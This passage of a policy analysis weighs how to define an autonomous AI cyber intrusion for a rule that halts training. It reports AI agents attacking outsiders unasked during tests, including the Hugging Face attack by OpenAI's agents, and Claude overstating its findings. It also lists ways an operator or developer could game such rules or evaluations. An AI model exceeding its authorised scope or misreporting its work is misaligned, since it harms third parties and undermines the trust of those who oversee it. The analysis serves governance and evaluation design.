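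These results confirm that the International AI Safety Report's finding about long sequences is out of date, at least for the strongest models. Its statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack is also out of date, because Google has since described exploit_agent as one. It is less clear that the trouble Claude had with false findings in 2025 is over. The hash in Zero Energy is easy to check, since it either belongs to the administrator's account or doesn't. But some of Claude's false claims were about how important its findings were, which can't be checked that way. A range that required the agent to identify the company's most valuable research would test this better.

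### The removal test

In the removal test, investigators judge whether an operation would still have succeeded without its human steps. To do so, they have to decide what replaces each step. They replace an approval with an automatic "yes". They remove a hint or correction entirely, and the agent carries on with what it knows. For a routine chore, such as ending a hung program, they can substitute ordinary software that any attacker could set up. They keep the original goal, since without it there would be no operation to test.

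In GTG-1002, automatic approval would have let Claude go straight to exploitation. Without people to check the credentials it reported, Claude would have wasted time on passwords that didn't work, and the operators would have received some invented findings. But the genuine passwords would still have opened the databases, so some of the intrusions would probably have succeeded.

The Mexican breach is harder to judge. The operator gave a new order after every five commands or so, and the attack would have stopped without any orders. But Claude might have managed with one broad goal in their place, and the records aren't enough to tell whether it could have.

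The record of an attack usually can't establish whether the humans were needed, because the removal test depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing, and the record shows only what they did. This is the main reason for testing AI systems without people.

A log can still sometimes be good evidence of whether the agent needed its operator. Suppose it shows the agent failing ten times to log in to Calder's accounts server, then the operator typing the right command and the attack continuing. The agent probably needed the operator there, although it might have succeeded on the eleventh attempt. If the log instead shows an attack succeeding while the operator was asleep, the agent was able to do it alone, at least against that victim. A success with the operator present doesn't settle whether the agent could have done it alone.

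People also take part for reasons other than need. An operator may distrust a new tool, worry about being noticed, or answer to a superior who wants someone in charge. Airline pilots sit at the controls during automatic landings, but their presence doesn't show that the aircraft couldn't have landed by itself.

Criminals and spies probably wouldn't keep supervising their AI agents if it didn't help, but help can be useful without being necessary. If ten minutes of checking raises the chance of success from 80 to 90 percent, many operators would do it, even though most of their attacks would have succeeded without it.

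Human participation in a real attack doesn't show that the humans were necessary, so a developer that wants to avoid a halt can't cite their involvement as proof that its model is incapable of acting alone. If an autonomy trigger is based on capability, testing for it requires trials in which no human helps the model.

Trials without people are better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. Trials also produce a success rate rather than a yes or no, so the rule has to set a threshold. At a completion rate of 30 percent, which may look like failure, an attacker who makes three independent attempts would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network,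 earlier failures might alert the victim and make later attempts harder.

The most informative design would run the same model on the same network with and without a human expert. The institute didn't do this with Zero Energy. Zorz reports that the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though it thought a person steering the agent could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this range, so an expert could have made it faster or cheaper but couldn't have raised its observed completion rate.

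### What the ranges leave out

The most serious objection to relying on such trials is that no one responds to the attack. The two ranges that Mythos Preview attacked had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access once someone started looking for it. The trials therefore did not include lockouts by an alert administrator, which a human attacker might or might not handle better.

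Zorz lists other features that made the network easier to attack. The evaluators had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network. Thesis9 explains that the models effectively began with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore stronger evidence about spreading through a network than about breaking into one. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

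These are reasons to build better ranges, not to put people back on the attacker's side. A range can include a skilled security team and still give the agent no help. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these are much more complex and expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

The objection is also stronger for some rules than for others. Calder has sixty employees and probably nobody watching its network at night, so a range without defenders is fairly realistic for a rule about attacks on small companies, but less so for one about well-guarded targets. One of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical threshold requires new strategies for complete attacks on "hardened targets". OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November, and the institute thinks its own results support the rating. That seems right if "hardened" refers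 only to the network's configuration. If it also means that people are defending the network during the attack, Zero Energy can't establish that the model meets this requirement.

One could also object that the models did nothing alone, because the human evaluators supplied the computer, the hacking tools, the objective and the software that ran the agent. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, argues that risk should be assessed for the whole system, including the model, its tools and the software around it. On this view, testing a model by itself would understate the danger.

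An autonomy trigger should use that unit too, because attackers can get much of the setup for free. Evaluators should supply public playbooks for the same reason. The trial still shows what the system does when nobody helps it after the start.

The objective is more suspect than the tools as a source of human help. In Zero Energy, it specified which account's hash to recover, so the agents could tell exactly when they had succeeded. An attacker who wants Calder's contracts may not know which machine holds them or which account can open them. Evaluators could reduce this help by giving a vaguer goal, such as finding the company's most valuable documents, and leaving the agent to work out what that requires.

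The hardest gap to close is the work outside the victim's network. Somebody has to rent servers, open accounts with AI companies, pay the bills and replace whatever gets shut down. After the theft, somebody may have to negotiate a ransom or find a buyer. Zero Energy had no internet access, so an agent could not do any of this there.

Safety makes that difficult to change, because an evaluator can hardly let an agent rent criminals' servers or sell stolen data to see whether it can. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people and organisations in July, and that it tightened controls on internet access before resuming. The agents had been given internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker.

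How much this matters depends on what the rule covers. A rule about intrusions can ignore the sale of the data, which happens outside the victim's systems. Renting servers comes before the intrusion, and one person can do it for hundreds of victims at once. Losing accounts in the middle of an attack is stronger evidence that humans are needed. Anthropic banned the accounts behind GTG-1002, and Claude could not have replaced them after its session had ended. But an attacker who runs an openly available model on their own hardware has no AI account for a company to ban.

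## How the definition could be evaded

Even if an agent needs no human help to rob Calder Freight, its operator can still involve a human, or make it look as if one was involved, so that the attack falls outside a rule about autonomous intrusions. No attacker is known to have done this, because no rule yet halts training after an autonomous attack. But the likely methods are easy to foresee, so a rule-maker could prepare for most of them.

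### Who would want to

Most criminals have no reason to evade the definition. A ransomware gang worries about arrest and losing its accounts with AI companies. A halt on training would leave it with the models it already uses, and its own attack is unlikely to cause the halt.

Several states might agree to halt training if an AI system carries out an autonomous attack. A government that sponsors hackers and also wants its companies to keep building models would then want every attack to look human-led. So would a developer whose model was used in someone else's attack. The developer can't change what the attacker did, but it can choose which records to release and how to describe them, and it designs its own capability tests.

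Other people gain by exaggerating autonomy. A security company gets more attention for discovering the first autonomous attack than for discovering another assisted one, and some critics suspected this motive behind Anthropic's announcement of GTG-1002. A defendant may prefer to say that the agent acted on its own rather than admit to directing it. A hostile government might stage an unattended attack with a rival country's model if one such attack were enough to stop work on the model's successor. The definition therefore has to work when people hide human involvement as well as when they invent it.

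### Ways to add a human

The easiest way to evade the definition is to add approvals that have no effect on the intrusion. Calder's attacker might set the framework to require approval for every command and pay someone to press "y" every 12 seconds. A rule can discount such nominal approvals, but an operator who knows about the rule could stage refusals, for example by rejecting every twentieth request. Investigators should then compare the requests the operator refused with those they approved. If the operator rejected a harmless request to list a folder and seconds later approved one that was bound to set off an alarm, the refusals probably aren't evidence of human direction.

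An operator can also appear to choose victims that the agent selected. Suppose an agent ranks 5,000 haulage companies by the weakness of their websites and lists the 50 weakest, and the operator copies those names into the prompt one at a time. This could evade the definition only if the definition gives weight to who named the victim. In that case, investigators could ask how far the agent and the operator each narrowed the field. Here the agent cut 5,000 companies to 50, and the operator removed none. An operator who removed companies that deliver to hospitals would have made a real choice, though a limited one.

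An operator could add human starts by splitting a campaign into parts. The robbery of Calder, for example, could be divided into reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and exfiltration, with a button press to begin each. No single operation would then be a complete intrusion. American banking law addresses a similar tactic. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, counting a customer's transactions over a day together, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime. A rule about intrusions could likewise combine operations that share an operator and a purpose. The five button presses would then be approvals within one attack, and would count as human direction only if they were real decisions. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which California dropped from SB 53, would have made combining easier. But the rule must not combine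 attacks by unconnected people just because they all use ARTEX.

If the rule uses a percentage, whoever counts the actions can manipulate the result. The instruction "get the customer contracts from Calder Freight" takes 46 keystrokes. If each keystroke counts as a human action and the agent's entire six-hour session counts as one AI action, the human share is 98 percent. Someone could also leave out AI actions by submitting records from only one AI provider when the attack used two. The rule should therefore define in advance what counts as one action and require a list of every AI system involved.

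An operator who had little to do with an attack could claim to have directed it by pointing to a long playbook that carries their name but was written by a chatbot. The fix is to test whether an ordinary program could have followed the playbook, whoever wrote it. Conversely, an expert who wants to claim that an attack was autonomous can plan each step but put every instruction in a playbook instead of the live prompts, so that the logs contain no human input after the start.

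Developers have the most control over capability evaluations. Suppose a model can get through a cyber range alone, but the developer's procedure has an engineer copy each stolen password from one window to another. The developer could truthfully report that the model succeeded "with human assistance" and had never succeeded without it. Replacing the engineer with a short script and rerunning the test would fix this. Evaluators have good reason to keep someone present who can stop a run, since agents have attacked outsiders during tests, so the rule should specify that a person who only monitors a test does not change its result.

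### The driver-assistance parallel

California has faced a similar problem with cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates autonomous vehicles, but state law excludes driver-assistance systems that can't drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator" (statute quoted in Tesla's 2026 filing to another state regulator). The exclusion has kept Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature outside rules that applied to its competitors. Companies such as Waymo and Zoox had to report all crashes during testing, as well as "disengagements", in which the system failed or met a situation that required the human driver to intervene (Los Angeles Times, *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets*, 2022).

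Tesla's correspondence with the DMV shows how much the classification relied on the company's own description. In a December 2020 letter, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, a company lawyer wrote that even the final release of Tesla's city-streets feature would be SAE Level 2 driver assistance. Tesla did not expect any change that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the system.

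California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021) contains the department's notes of a March 2021 call with Tesla. The pilot then had 824 vehicles, 71 of them driven by people who did not work for Tesla, and the company was about to double it. When officials asked about Elon Musk's prediction of full autonomy by the end of the year, a Tesla representative said it did not match "engineering reality". Tesla was tracking disengagements itself and using video of them to improve the software. In April the DMV wrote to Tesla to record the company's assurance that the feature was Level 2 and its promise to seek permits for anything higher. In January 2022 the department's director told a state senator that the feature was outside the rules because it required a human operator, but that the department would revisit the question.

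The software did need a driver, so it would be unfair to call this a trick. Tesla told the DMV that the software would have to go one or two million miles between driver interactions to reach a higher level of automation. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2021) agreed that the feature worked as driver assistance at the time. He argued that the testing rules applied anyway, because Tesla was developing it into a self-driving system and its customers were doing the work of test drivers. State law requires test drivers to sit behind the wheel and monitor the car, so their presence can't be enough to exempt it. Smith also notes that under later versions of J3016, the SAE standard, it is "incorrect to classify" a feature as driver assistance merely because road tests require supervision.

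A car's SAE automation level depends on what the driver is supposed to do, so a driver who stops paying attention doesn't move the car to a higher level. An AI developer could similarly require customers to review every action of its hacking agent, then call the agent an assistant even though hardly any of them do. A rule can avoid this by classifying the agent by what it does when nobody reviews its actions.

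The difference in reporting continued into 2026. In March an official at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, said that Tesla's ride service was "not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Waymo and Zoox have to report the location of each trip, the miles driven, and any stoppage that lasts more than two minutes or needs remote intervention.

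California counts Waymo's cars as autonomous even though they sometimes ask for human approval. According to Tesla's filing, Waymo's cars ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing junctions during a blackout. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, the requests overwhelmed the staff and cars stopped in traffic. California's approach, in which an occasional approval doesn't turn an autonomous system into an assisted one, is a useful precedent for a rule about intrusions.

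The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. The rules couldn't remove the exclusion for driver assistance, because it is in the statute, but they make it easier to challenge a manufacturer's classification. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department can rely on demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous. A January draft, the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), provides that a person monitoring a test vehicle does not affect its status, which is the wording that capability evaluations need.

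The department also dropped disengagement reports, because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and revealed little about safety. Companies must now report only takeovers that respond to a system failure. Applying the same rule to intrusions would stop people from padding the human share, because investigators would count only the interventions that kept the attack from failing.

The CPUC may still close the gap for ride services. CPUC (2025) included driver-assistance systems in the scope of a new rulemaking, but they were not part of the first set of issues. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers that first set.

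Tesla also had a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* reports that the department upheld a judge's findings against the company and gave it 60 days to address its use of the term "autopilot". Tesla had stressed the human driver's role to its regulator while stressing the car's independence to its customers. An AI company could describe an agent in the same two ways, so a regulator should compare what the company tells each audience.

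### What could prove the human's role

Investigators of an intrusion have four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's logs | Each instruction, when it arrived and what the model did next | Work outside the provider's systems, and whether anyone was watching |
| Request tempo | Whether a person could have made or approved each request | Who set the goal, and whether someone was ready to stop the attack |
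| A server recovered from the attacker | Playbooks, settings, chat histories, and whether the code waits for approval | Whether the files are complete, and what the operator did elsewhere |
| The victim's records | When each action reached the victim and what it did | Whether a person or an agent decided on it |

An attack's speed is more useful for disproving a claim of human control than for proving one. The speed of the PaperCut campaign, for example, would rule out a claim that someone had considered each victim separately. A slow attack is much weaker evidence of human control, because an operator can program random pauses to imitate someone reading and thinking.

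Comparing the provider's log with Calder's helps show whether an instruction led to an action. If the provider's log shows the operator typing "try the accounts server" at 14:03, and Calder's shows the first login attempt there at 14:04, the instruction probably caused the attempt. If the attempt came at 14:01, the agent tried the server before the operator suggested it. But the provider may also be the developer whose training is in question, so an independent body should have access to the full logs, not just extracts the company selects.

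Much of this evidence disappears when the operator runs an openly available model on their own machines. No provider has a record of the prompts, and no account links one attack to another. The only direct record of the instructions is on a computer that the operator can wipe or fill with invented approvals. Calder's logs would still record how fast the commands arrived, but not whether a person typed them. Even partial use of local models, which Otto reports for exploit_agent, leaves gaps in any company's logs. Governments can easily afford the hardware, so some of the operators with the strongest motive to evade a rule are also the hardest to investigate.

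### Who should have to prove it

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. An accuser who must prove that no human was meaningfully involved has to do so mostly from records that the accused holds. The accused only needs to raise doubt, and a few typed approvals might be enough. The American advocacy group ARI describes a related weakness in SB 53, which has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

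In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposes putting the burden of proof on the side that claims human control. He is writing about armed drones, whose software determines whether they attack by remote control or autonomously. Inspecting the software in advance wouldn't help much, because an army could replace it after the inspectors left. He would instead check each attack afterwards, an approach he and Mark Gubrud set out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013).

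Under this scheme the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. The drone separately records when it fired. Software then computes a hash of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash, so an international organisation can collect the hashes without learning military secrets. Months later the organisation asks for some of the original records, at random or because something looked suspicious, and checks that they still produce the same hashes. Grounds for suspicion include reactions too fast for a person and swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators.

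A military hacking unit could keep similar records, but governments tend to deny their intrusions, and they can't prove that a human controlled an attack without admitting to it. Drone operators usually don't have this problem. Hashes also show only that nobody has changed a record since it was made, so they would authenticate a video of someone pressing "y" 300 times an hour just as well as one of a careful operator. Altmann acknowledges the need to study systematically how people might cheat the scheme.

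The burden of proof is harder to assign when the developer claiming human control had no part in the attack. Suppose a criminal uses a company's model to rob Calder, then deletes all records of the attack. If missing records count as proof of autonomy, the company must halt training because it can't produce records it never had. Anyone who wanted to stop the company's work could do so by using its model in an attack and keeping no records.

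The burden of proof could instead shift during the investigation. The accuser would first have to produce some evidence of autonomy, such as a pace no person could match or a recovered framework with no human checkpoints. The other side would then have to show that people made real decisions. A developer without the attacker's records could offer an independent trial in which its model fails to carry out a comparable attack without human help. This would not be conclusive, but the developer could obtain the evidence without the attacker's cooperation. For a duty only to report an incident, a rule could reasonably presume autonomy whenever the records are missing, because an unnecessary report does far less harm than an unnecessary halt.

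## Where the line could sit, tested on the recorded cases

An autonomy trigger needs a definition exact enough that two investigators with the same evidence would reach the same answer. The five definitions below were constructed for analysis. "Launch" means the moment someone starts the system that goes on to attack. The "attacking side" means the operator and anyone helping the operator. If nobody ordered the attack, it means the staff of the developer whose system carried it out.

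- **A: no human action.** An intrusion is autonomous if nobody on the attacking side takes any part in it between the launch and the end of the attack.
- **B: no approval before entry.** An intrusion is autonomous if nobody on the attacking side approves a step between the naming of the target and the system's first access to it.
- **C: no change of course.** An intrusion is autonomous if no decision that a person on the attacking side makes after the launch changes the course of the attack.
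- **D: 90 percent AI.** An intrusion is autonomous if AI does at least 90 percent of the work after the launch, measured in the hours an experienced hacker would have needed for the same tasks.
- **E: success alone in a test.** A system is autonomous if, with nobody helping it after the launch, it completes a specified intrusion at or above a stated success rate.

If no person names the target, the period in B starts when the system picks one. The comparison for E uses a success rate of 50 percent and The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack.

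Line A resembles Google's phrase "without a human in the loop", which Otto quotes, and the American weapons directive's "without further intervention by an operator". B is similar to what Sophos calls an AI-orchestrated intrusion, although that category allows some oversight along the way. C has no exact counterpart, but it shares the idea behind "meaningful human control" that a person's involvement should make a difference. D's number is the top of Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002. E is a version of OpenAI's Critical level with a named network and a pass mark.

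| Case | A: no human action | B: no approval before entry | C: no change of course | D: 90 percent AI | E: success alone in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 extortion campaign | No; operator gave orders | Unknown; confirmations off, but orders continued | No; orders directed the work | Unknown; no measurement | Unknown; system untested |
| GTG-1002 | No; people approved steps | No; people approved exploitation | No; people checked and sometimes stopped work | Unknown; estimate is 80–90 percent | Unknown; system untested |
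| Six-hour credential theft | Unknown; no record of check-ins | Unknown; first entry probably by hand | Unknown; no record of later decisions | Unknown; no count of human work | Unknown; system untested |
| exploit_agent | Unknown; steps after entry unclear | Yes; tool asks for no approval | Unknown; steps after entry unclear | Unknown; steps after entry unclear | Unknown; models not named |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes; staff found out afterwards | Yes; nobody approved it | Yes; nobody steered it | Yes; agents did all the work | Unknown; one attack gives no success rate |
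| Morris worm (control) | Yes; ran unattended | Yes; nobody approved entries | Yes; nobody steered it | No; contained no AI | No; fixed methods |

A real attack can't settle E, because a single outcome doesn't establish a rate. Separate evaluations of the models give some indication. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026, so the Claude models behind the two 2025 campaigns would probably have failed it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every run on Zero Energy. But that range is much harder, and OpenAI's other model did most of the attacking.

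The framework around a model can also change the result. Unit 42 built a system called Zealot, where a supervisor agent directs three specialist agents and passes on what each has found. In sandbox tests, Zealot exploited a flaw in a server, stole credentials, impersonated a service account and copied data out of a cloud database. A model tested without such a framework might stall halfway through the same attack.

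### Where the definitions disagree

A, B and C all count the Morris worm as autonomous, because they consider only what people did. A rule that used any of them alone could halt AI training over a program with no AI in it. The obvious fix is to also require that AI made choices during the attack that an ordinary program with the same instructions could not have made. The worm fails this condition, while exploit_agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face meet it.

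E excludes worm-like programs only if evaluators keep the test network secret or change it between runs. Otherwise, someone who had seen The Last Ones could write a script for its 32 steps, and the script would succeed every time.

GTG-1002 falls outside B because of a human review that took 2 to 10 minutes in Anthropic's worked example. If the operators had automated the approval, the attack would have met B, even though Claude would have done the same things. The result also depends on when access begins. Claude had probably interfered with the victim's server before the review, while testing its exploit. If that counts as access, the approval came too late and the attack meets B. A rule based on B should specify which event counts as access, such as the first command that runs on a victim's machine.

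B could also rank the two 2025 campaigns in the wrong order. If only formal approvals count, the extortion campaign could qualify as autonomous while GTG-1002 does not, even though the extortionist directed Claude much more closely. An order to break in should therefore count as an approval.

GTG-1002 does not meet C because people checked the credentials Claude reported and sometimes typed "Don't continue". The attacks on some targets may meet it, though, since the operators may have changed nothing in them. Software could take over much of the checking. CyberInsider describes Recon, an AI reconnaissance platform that Google's analysts found on an exposed server and that could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets. With a tool like that, a similar campaign might need so little human judgement that it would meet C.

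Sophos nevertheless treats GTG-1002 as the fullest documented example of its most autonomous category. That classification makes sense for a company advising defenders, who face much the same attack whether or not a person approves it, but it is too loose for a rule that halts training.

B is the only definition that the public evidence on exploit_agent settles. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the tool turned up on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers prepare tools and store files. The software is good evidence of what the tool can do, and the stolen data of break-ins at real organisations. But the published accounts don't include a log of a complete attack from launch to theft. The Google analyst who spoke to Information Age claimed automation only up to the point of entry.

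If investigators accepted Google's broader claim that no human was in the loop at any stage, the answers for A, C and D would also become yes. A halt could then depend on one sentence in a company's quarterly report. Google develops frontier models itself, so its competitors would probably want stronger evidence.

Even a firm yes would not settle whose training should stop, because exploit_agent used several commercial and locally hosted models. It would also be limited evidence of the models' ability. Riley reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on flaws that an update has already fixed, because there is a limited amount of code to study. The update shows roughly where the flaw is, so a model that succeeds this way might still be poor at finding unknown flaws.

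### When each line was first crossed

The dates depend heavily on whether the rule includes the condition about choices made by AI.

| Definition | As written | With the condition about AI's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | November 1988, Morris worm | July 2026 at the latest, Hugging Face attack |
| B | November 1988, Morris worm | Possibly by June 2025, extortion campaign; July 2026 at the latest |
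| C | November 1988, Morris worm | July 2026 at the latest, Hugging Face attack |
| D | Possibly September 2025, GTG-1002; July 2026 at the latest | Same |
| E | May 2026 at 50 percent; April 2026 at 30 percent | Same |

The real dates for A and C could be slightly earlier. The Medicare breach happened in June 2026, and CyberInsider dates the six-hour theft to the second quarter of that year. Either attack could qualify if no human intervened, although Google did not regard the theft as fully autonomous.

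No one can apply a conduct rule until they know what happened. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the Hugging Face attack began on 9 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. A system would have met E in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

This comparison makes E look better than it should, because it uses a range and a success rate chosen after the results were known. If the rule had named Zero Energy instead, the first recorded crossing would have come in December. The May result also came from an Anthropic model, so a halt that applied only to the developer whose model crossed the line would not have stopped OpenAI's tests.

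### What the errors cost

A needless halt delays a developer relative to its competitors. It also weakens the rule, because a government that has stopped its companies for two false alarms may refuse to stop them a third time.

A loosely drawn line can also include ordinary security work. Riley reports that after PaperCut's flaws became public, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. A rule that halted training whenever a model could write such exploits would stop work on tools that defenders already use.

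A strict line has the opposite problem. By the time an attack meets A, victims have lost data and the attackers already have the model. Halting training would not take that model away from them; it would only prevent a more capable successor. Some warning signs would not meet any of A to D, because they come before an intrusion. SiliconANGLE reports that an alleged Chinese espionage group used Google's Gemini to design a framework that would run the early stages of an intrusion by itself. Google disabled the group's assets before it got beyond trying to build the framework.

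How strict the line should be depends on the relative size of these costs. Let p be the probability that a system really has the feared ability, H the cost of a needless halt, and M the net harm from failing to halt a system that does have it. Halting is better when the expected harm from carrying on exceeds the expected cost of stopping:

p × M > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (H + M)

Developers should stop once the probability that the trigger has been met passes 10 percent if a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a needless halt, or 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad. Much of the disagreement between people who want a loose line and people who want a strict one is therefore about how much harm a more capable model could do, which better evidence about past attacks won't resolve.

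### The case for each line

Definition A leaves the least room for argument because nobody has to calculate a human share or judge whether an approval was sincere. It would therefore suit a rule whose consequences apply automatically. But a single message from the operator takes an attack outside A, and it is hard to prove that no one sent one. The definition also should not count people as taking part if they affected the attack by accident, such as an engineer who ended some of the agents' runs to free up computers without knowing about the attack.

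B is attractive because investigators can often check it from the framework's code alone, and because a person who must approve every entry limits the number of victims. However, it doesn't cover anything after entry, which is when Calder Freight would lose its contracts.

C comes closest to what most people mean by human control, because nominal approvals and only watching don't affect whether an intrusion counts as autonomous. Its main drawback is that, like the removal test, it depends on what would have happened without each decision. Asking instead whether the operator would have refused a bad request is fairer to careful operators, but the answer is no easier to prove.

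Unlike under A, one keystroke doesn't change the result under D, and D relates to how many victims a team can attack. But skilled hours are hard to estimate, so investigators would be tempted to use counts from logs instead, and the result would depend on what they counted. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. If a person had added 700 separate steps to that attack, the AI's share would have been 96 percent by actions and just under 90 percent by clusters. Failed actions would also raise the AI's share, and most of the 17,600 failed and led nowhere, according to Fortune (2026).

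E is the only one of the five that evaluators can apply before anyone is harmed. It applies to an identifiable model, other evaluators can repeat the test, and an attacker can't change the result by adding a fake approver. The choice of test range matters, though. The computer scientist Craig Costello told Information Age that state-backed hackers keep an edge in long, targeted operations, while AI lets smaller criminal groups do work that used to need a specialist. A range with ordinary defences is enough to measure the second danger, which a heavily defended range would reveal too late.

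E also needs a stated budget. According to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, the AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in one set of tests. With a larger limit, the models could carry out attacks that would take people longer to complete. Evaluators shouldn't assume that attackers have to limit their spending. Matthews reports that some criminals run AI systems on hijacked cloud accounts, and that some victims have been charged more than $100,000 in a single day.

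### Combining a conduct test with a capability test

A rule could use both kinds of test. Suppose the tests err independently, and each misses 20 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

| The rule halts training if | Dangerous systems missed | Other systems halted |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone is positive | 20% | 10% |
| Both tests are positive | 36% | 1% |
| Either test is positive | 4% | 19% |

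Real errors would overlap, so the differences would be smaller. Requiring both tests would still miss more, and requiring either would still halt more.

Evaluators should test the capabilities of every frontier model on a schedule, and an attack should bring the next test forward. In either case, the test result would determine whether to halt the system. If only an attack could start an inquiry, a halt would require both an attack and evidence of dangerous capability, so a dangerous system that hadn't yet attacked anyone would never be tested.

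The first stage can have a loose threshold because an inquiry takes little effort. An inquiry could begin whenever AI carries out the entry, the lateral movement or the exfiltration without a person directing each step. All five AI cases in the comparison would probably qualify, but the worm would not. The two 2025 campaigns would then most likely have led to an inquiry but no halt, given how models performed on The Last Ones before April 2026. Sophos similarly recommends that defenders label an incident quickly when it arrives and analyze it in detail afterwards.

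An inquiry would also improve the capability test. Investigators who recover an attacker's framework can give it to the evaluators, who would otherwise have to guess how well criminals can equip a model, and investigators may also learn which models the attacker used. By late 2026 there were too many AI-run attacks to investigate each one, so it would make sense to open one inquiry per model and add new attacks to it.

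The same formula can also show when an inquiry should come before a halt. This example keeps the assumption that a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a needless halt. It also assumes that an inquiry is a fiftieth as bad as a needless halt and always reaches the right answer, but that a tenth of the harm from a missed trigger occurs while the inquiry is running. An inquiry is then better than doing nothing once the probability that the trigger has been met passes about 0.25 percent, and better than an immediate halt until that probability reaches about 52 percent. Above that, the developer should halt first and investigate afterwards. These numbers are invented, but under most plausible ones a quick inquiry is the best first step across a wide range of probabilities.

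An inquiry can be quick when the developer cooperates. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). An attacker who runs local models and wipes the server could delay an inquiry for months, so the rule needs a deadline after which the capability test goes ahead without the attacker's records.

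A capability test shouldn't be the only test, because it doesn't measure whether a model would attack outsiders unasked. An inquiry that finds an unauthorised attack should be able to suspend training of the model involved, whatever its score. OpenAI voluntarily suspended training of its research model after the Hugging Face attack.
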